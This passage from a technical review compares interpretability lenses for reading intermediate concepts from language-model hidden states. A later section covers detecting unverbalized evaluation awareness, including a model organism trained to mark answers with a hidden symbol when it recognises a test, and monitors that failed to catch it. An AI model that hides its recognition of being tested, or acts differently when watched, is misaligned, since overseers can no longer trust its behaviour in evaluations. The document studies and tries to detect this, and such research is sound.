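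For a larger comparison, they collected six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. They counted a concept as found at k if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, then combined the results for many values of k into one score. The same lenient rule inflated some Patchscope results, but here all three lenses had the same number of attempts.

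The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, but substantial for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspellings. It beat both other lenses even when averaged over only 10 texts. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts. In those prompts, the token after the position being read is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the output is unlikely to show the concept.

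The ranking reverses when the task is to match the model's output. The tuned lens then does best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Choosing a lens by Precision@1 alone would therefore rule out the one that is best at finding intermediate steps. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded more often.

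The most surprising result is that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's vectors for individual words are almost the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Nearly all of the difference between the two lenses' readings comes from the offset b_ℓ, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the readings became almost identical. The offset is the same for every text, so the tuned lens predicts better at these depths mainly because it better reflects how common each token is overall. In this model, at least, it doesn't translate early states into the right coordinates.

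That can't be true of every model, because a constant offset could not have produced the accurate early answers that Belrose and colleagues read from BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Still, early layers are generally hard for trained lenses. In GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that even a full-rank lens's predictions differ most from the model's output in the earliest layers.

A fourth method also suggests that training to predict the output is what makes a lens skip steps. The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built to read words of several tokens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete. The lens vector for word w is

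t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average state at the end of that word's passages, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states from all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Each vector therefore separates states that come just before its word from other states. On 126 two-step questions, the template lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers.

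### Why does the first third look empty?

Patching seems to contradict the Jacobian lens. In Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, patching a state from layer 6 (15% of the way through) already produces a correct description of Diana, Princess of Wales. The Jacobian lens's 38% would correspond to layer 15. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Early states may contain nothing the model could put into words, because the first layers are still interpreting the text. Or they may contain such content in a form the lens cannot read, because the lens averages effects over a long path to the final layer. The block pattern in the lens geometry fits both explanations.

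The layer 6 state must contain information that identifies Diana, but 34 more layers process it after the patch. Those layers may perform the same computation as in the original run, a limit that Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge.

A toy example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose an early state has a coordinate a that is 1 if the text has mentioned "Diana" and a coordinate b that is 1 if it has mentioned "Princess of". Both are otherwise 0. A later layer gives the word "royal" a score of

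2 · max(0, a + b − 1.5).

This score is 1 for Diana's state, (1, 1). If either coordinate is 0, both the score and its slope are 0. If one text in 1,000 contains both phrases, the average Jacobian is (0.002, 0.002), so the lens scores "royal" at only 0.004 for Diana's state. Patching that state runs the actual later layer and produces the full score of 1.

In this example, the state identifies Diana but doesn't yet represent "royal", which the later layer adds. The lens shows almost nothing because the effect depends on a rare combination. So the successful patch shows that the early state contains some information about Diana, but not that it already contains the description.

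Other evidence suggests that the lens is partly responsible for the poor readings in early layers, where a few dimensions account for most of the variation among J-lens vectors. If the vectors for "dog" and "tax" were (10, 0.1) and (10, 0), almost any state would give both words nearly the same score. Such a lens would give poor readings even if the state contained a clear concept.

The ambiguous-word test also shows that readings from the first third of the layers are noisy but not completely empty. When the input was an unambiguous country name, the name began to appear among the lens's top tokens within a few layers, well before 38% depth, though this mostly reflects the input word itself.

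A lens's readings also depend on how far the layer is from the target layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* fitted lenses to Ouro, a looped model that makes four passes through its layers. When the target was the final state, the lens returned punctuation throughout the first three passes, but when the target was the end of each pass, it found meaningful content from the second pass onwards. The first set of readings alone would have suggested that the model did nothing describable until its last pass.

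This failure is partly specific to Ouro, whose training forces the state at the end of each pass to be readable as a next-token prediction. The next pass then converts the state back into another form, and a linear map approximates this conversion poorly. Standard models are not trained to make their intermediate states readable in this way, so they may not have the same problem. Fitting a lens from early layers to a nearer target, as Wang and Reid did for the first 24 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, at least reduces the effect of distance.

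Their experiments also show why we can't use general measures of accuracy to tell whether a lens has failed. They tracked the idea of Italy in the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In Qwen, a matrix that skipped 39 layers predicted the model's top output token only 2% of the time, and the states it predicted had a cosine similarity of 0.19 to the real ones, but "Italy" was still readable. In Ouro, matrices that crossed from one pass to the next had a higher similarity, between 0.31 and 0.45, but "Italy" was no longer readable.

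The R-lens usually finds intermediate concepts in much earlier layers than the original lens does. Its matrix may supply part of the association between a state and a concept, but the difference also supports the conclusion that the original lens's early readings can't be a simple measure of what the states contain.

The evidence suggests that early states hold enough information to identify a name or a word, and that the lens misses at least some of it. There is much less evidence that early states hold the conclusions needed to answer a two-step question, which the lens usually finds in the middle band.

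### Lenses and trained readers on the same states

A few studies have applied a lens and a trained reader to the same hidden states, mostly to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with a natural language autoencoder at about 94,000 positions in test conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They scored each position by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words, averaged over the middle band. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested hidden awareness of a test at only 198 of these positions.

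On those 198 positions and 594 others, the lens scored a flagged position higher than an unflagged one 85% of the time, which is decent agreement between two very different methods. The lens would still produce many false alarms in practice, because only 0.2% of all positions are flagged. Rewriting the test prompts to look more like real use lowered the lens score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

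In another test, an AI agent used each method to assess 18 claims about the model's thinking in six conversations. Both methods read the state at 71% depth. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder in four conversations and worse in two. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder because the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used it.

In the conversation where Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the lens showed no Russian-specific words until the user mentioned vodka, although the autoencoder's descriptions had mentioned Russian from the start of the prompt. The behaviour came from faulty training examples, which makes the autoencoder's reading more credible. If the autoencoder is right, the lens missed relevant content at a depth where it normally works well, so an empty reading from the first third of the layers is even weaker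 evidence that relevant content is absent.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested lenses and oracles against a label that came from neither method. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. How often the symbol appears depends strongly on the prompt. It appeared in 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when the prompt identified the model as one that uses the symbol, and in 94% when the prompt also said that this was an evaluation.

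They then tried to predict the symbol from states that came before it, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring Jacobian lens readings, and activation oracles. They had built these on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. No method consistently beat chance.

This result is discouraging for all three approaches, but it doesn't show which layers contain the information. Donnelly and colleagues averaged the lens readings over layers 24 to 58, a range based on the middle band in Claude, and read the oracles' states at 25%, 50% and 75% depth. If only a few layers represent the recognition clearly, averaging over 35 layers could hide it. The model might also recognise the test only after the position being read.

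### How much of the boundary comes from the decoder?

The boundary near the end of the model is fairly well established. In the last few layers, the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses have nearly identical vectors and readings, and all three return the next token. Because the lenses use different matrices, this agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of any one method.

The start of the middle band depends much more on the decoder. For the question about Mars, readable content would first appear at about 58% depth with the logit lens, but some of it is readable closer to 38% with the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens also shows a word from 38% onward, but that word is the final answer. Someone using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had finished reasoning by 38% depth, when the Jacobian lens output suggests it had hardly begun.

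The counting rule can also change the result. About six unrelated words were readable at once in Claude when a word counted if it appeared at any layer in the middle band, but only one or two were readable at a single layer.

The ambiguous-word test is the best evidence that the early boundary is more than a property of the lens, but it supports a gradual change somewhere between about 20% and 50% of the way through Claude. It doesn't show when a particular concept first appears. Finding that would require at least two decoders with different weaknesses, such as a Jacobian lens and a Patchscope with its layers fixed in advance. If they disagree about the depth, the earlier estimate may only reflect how much the later layers computed after the patch.
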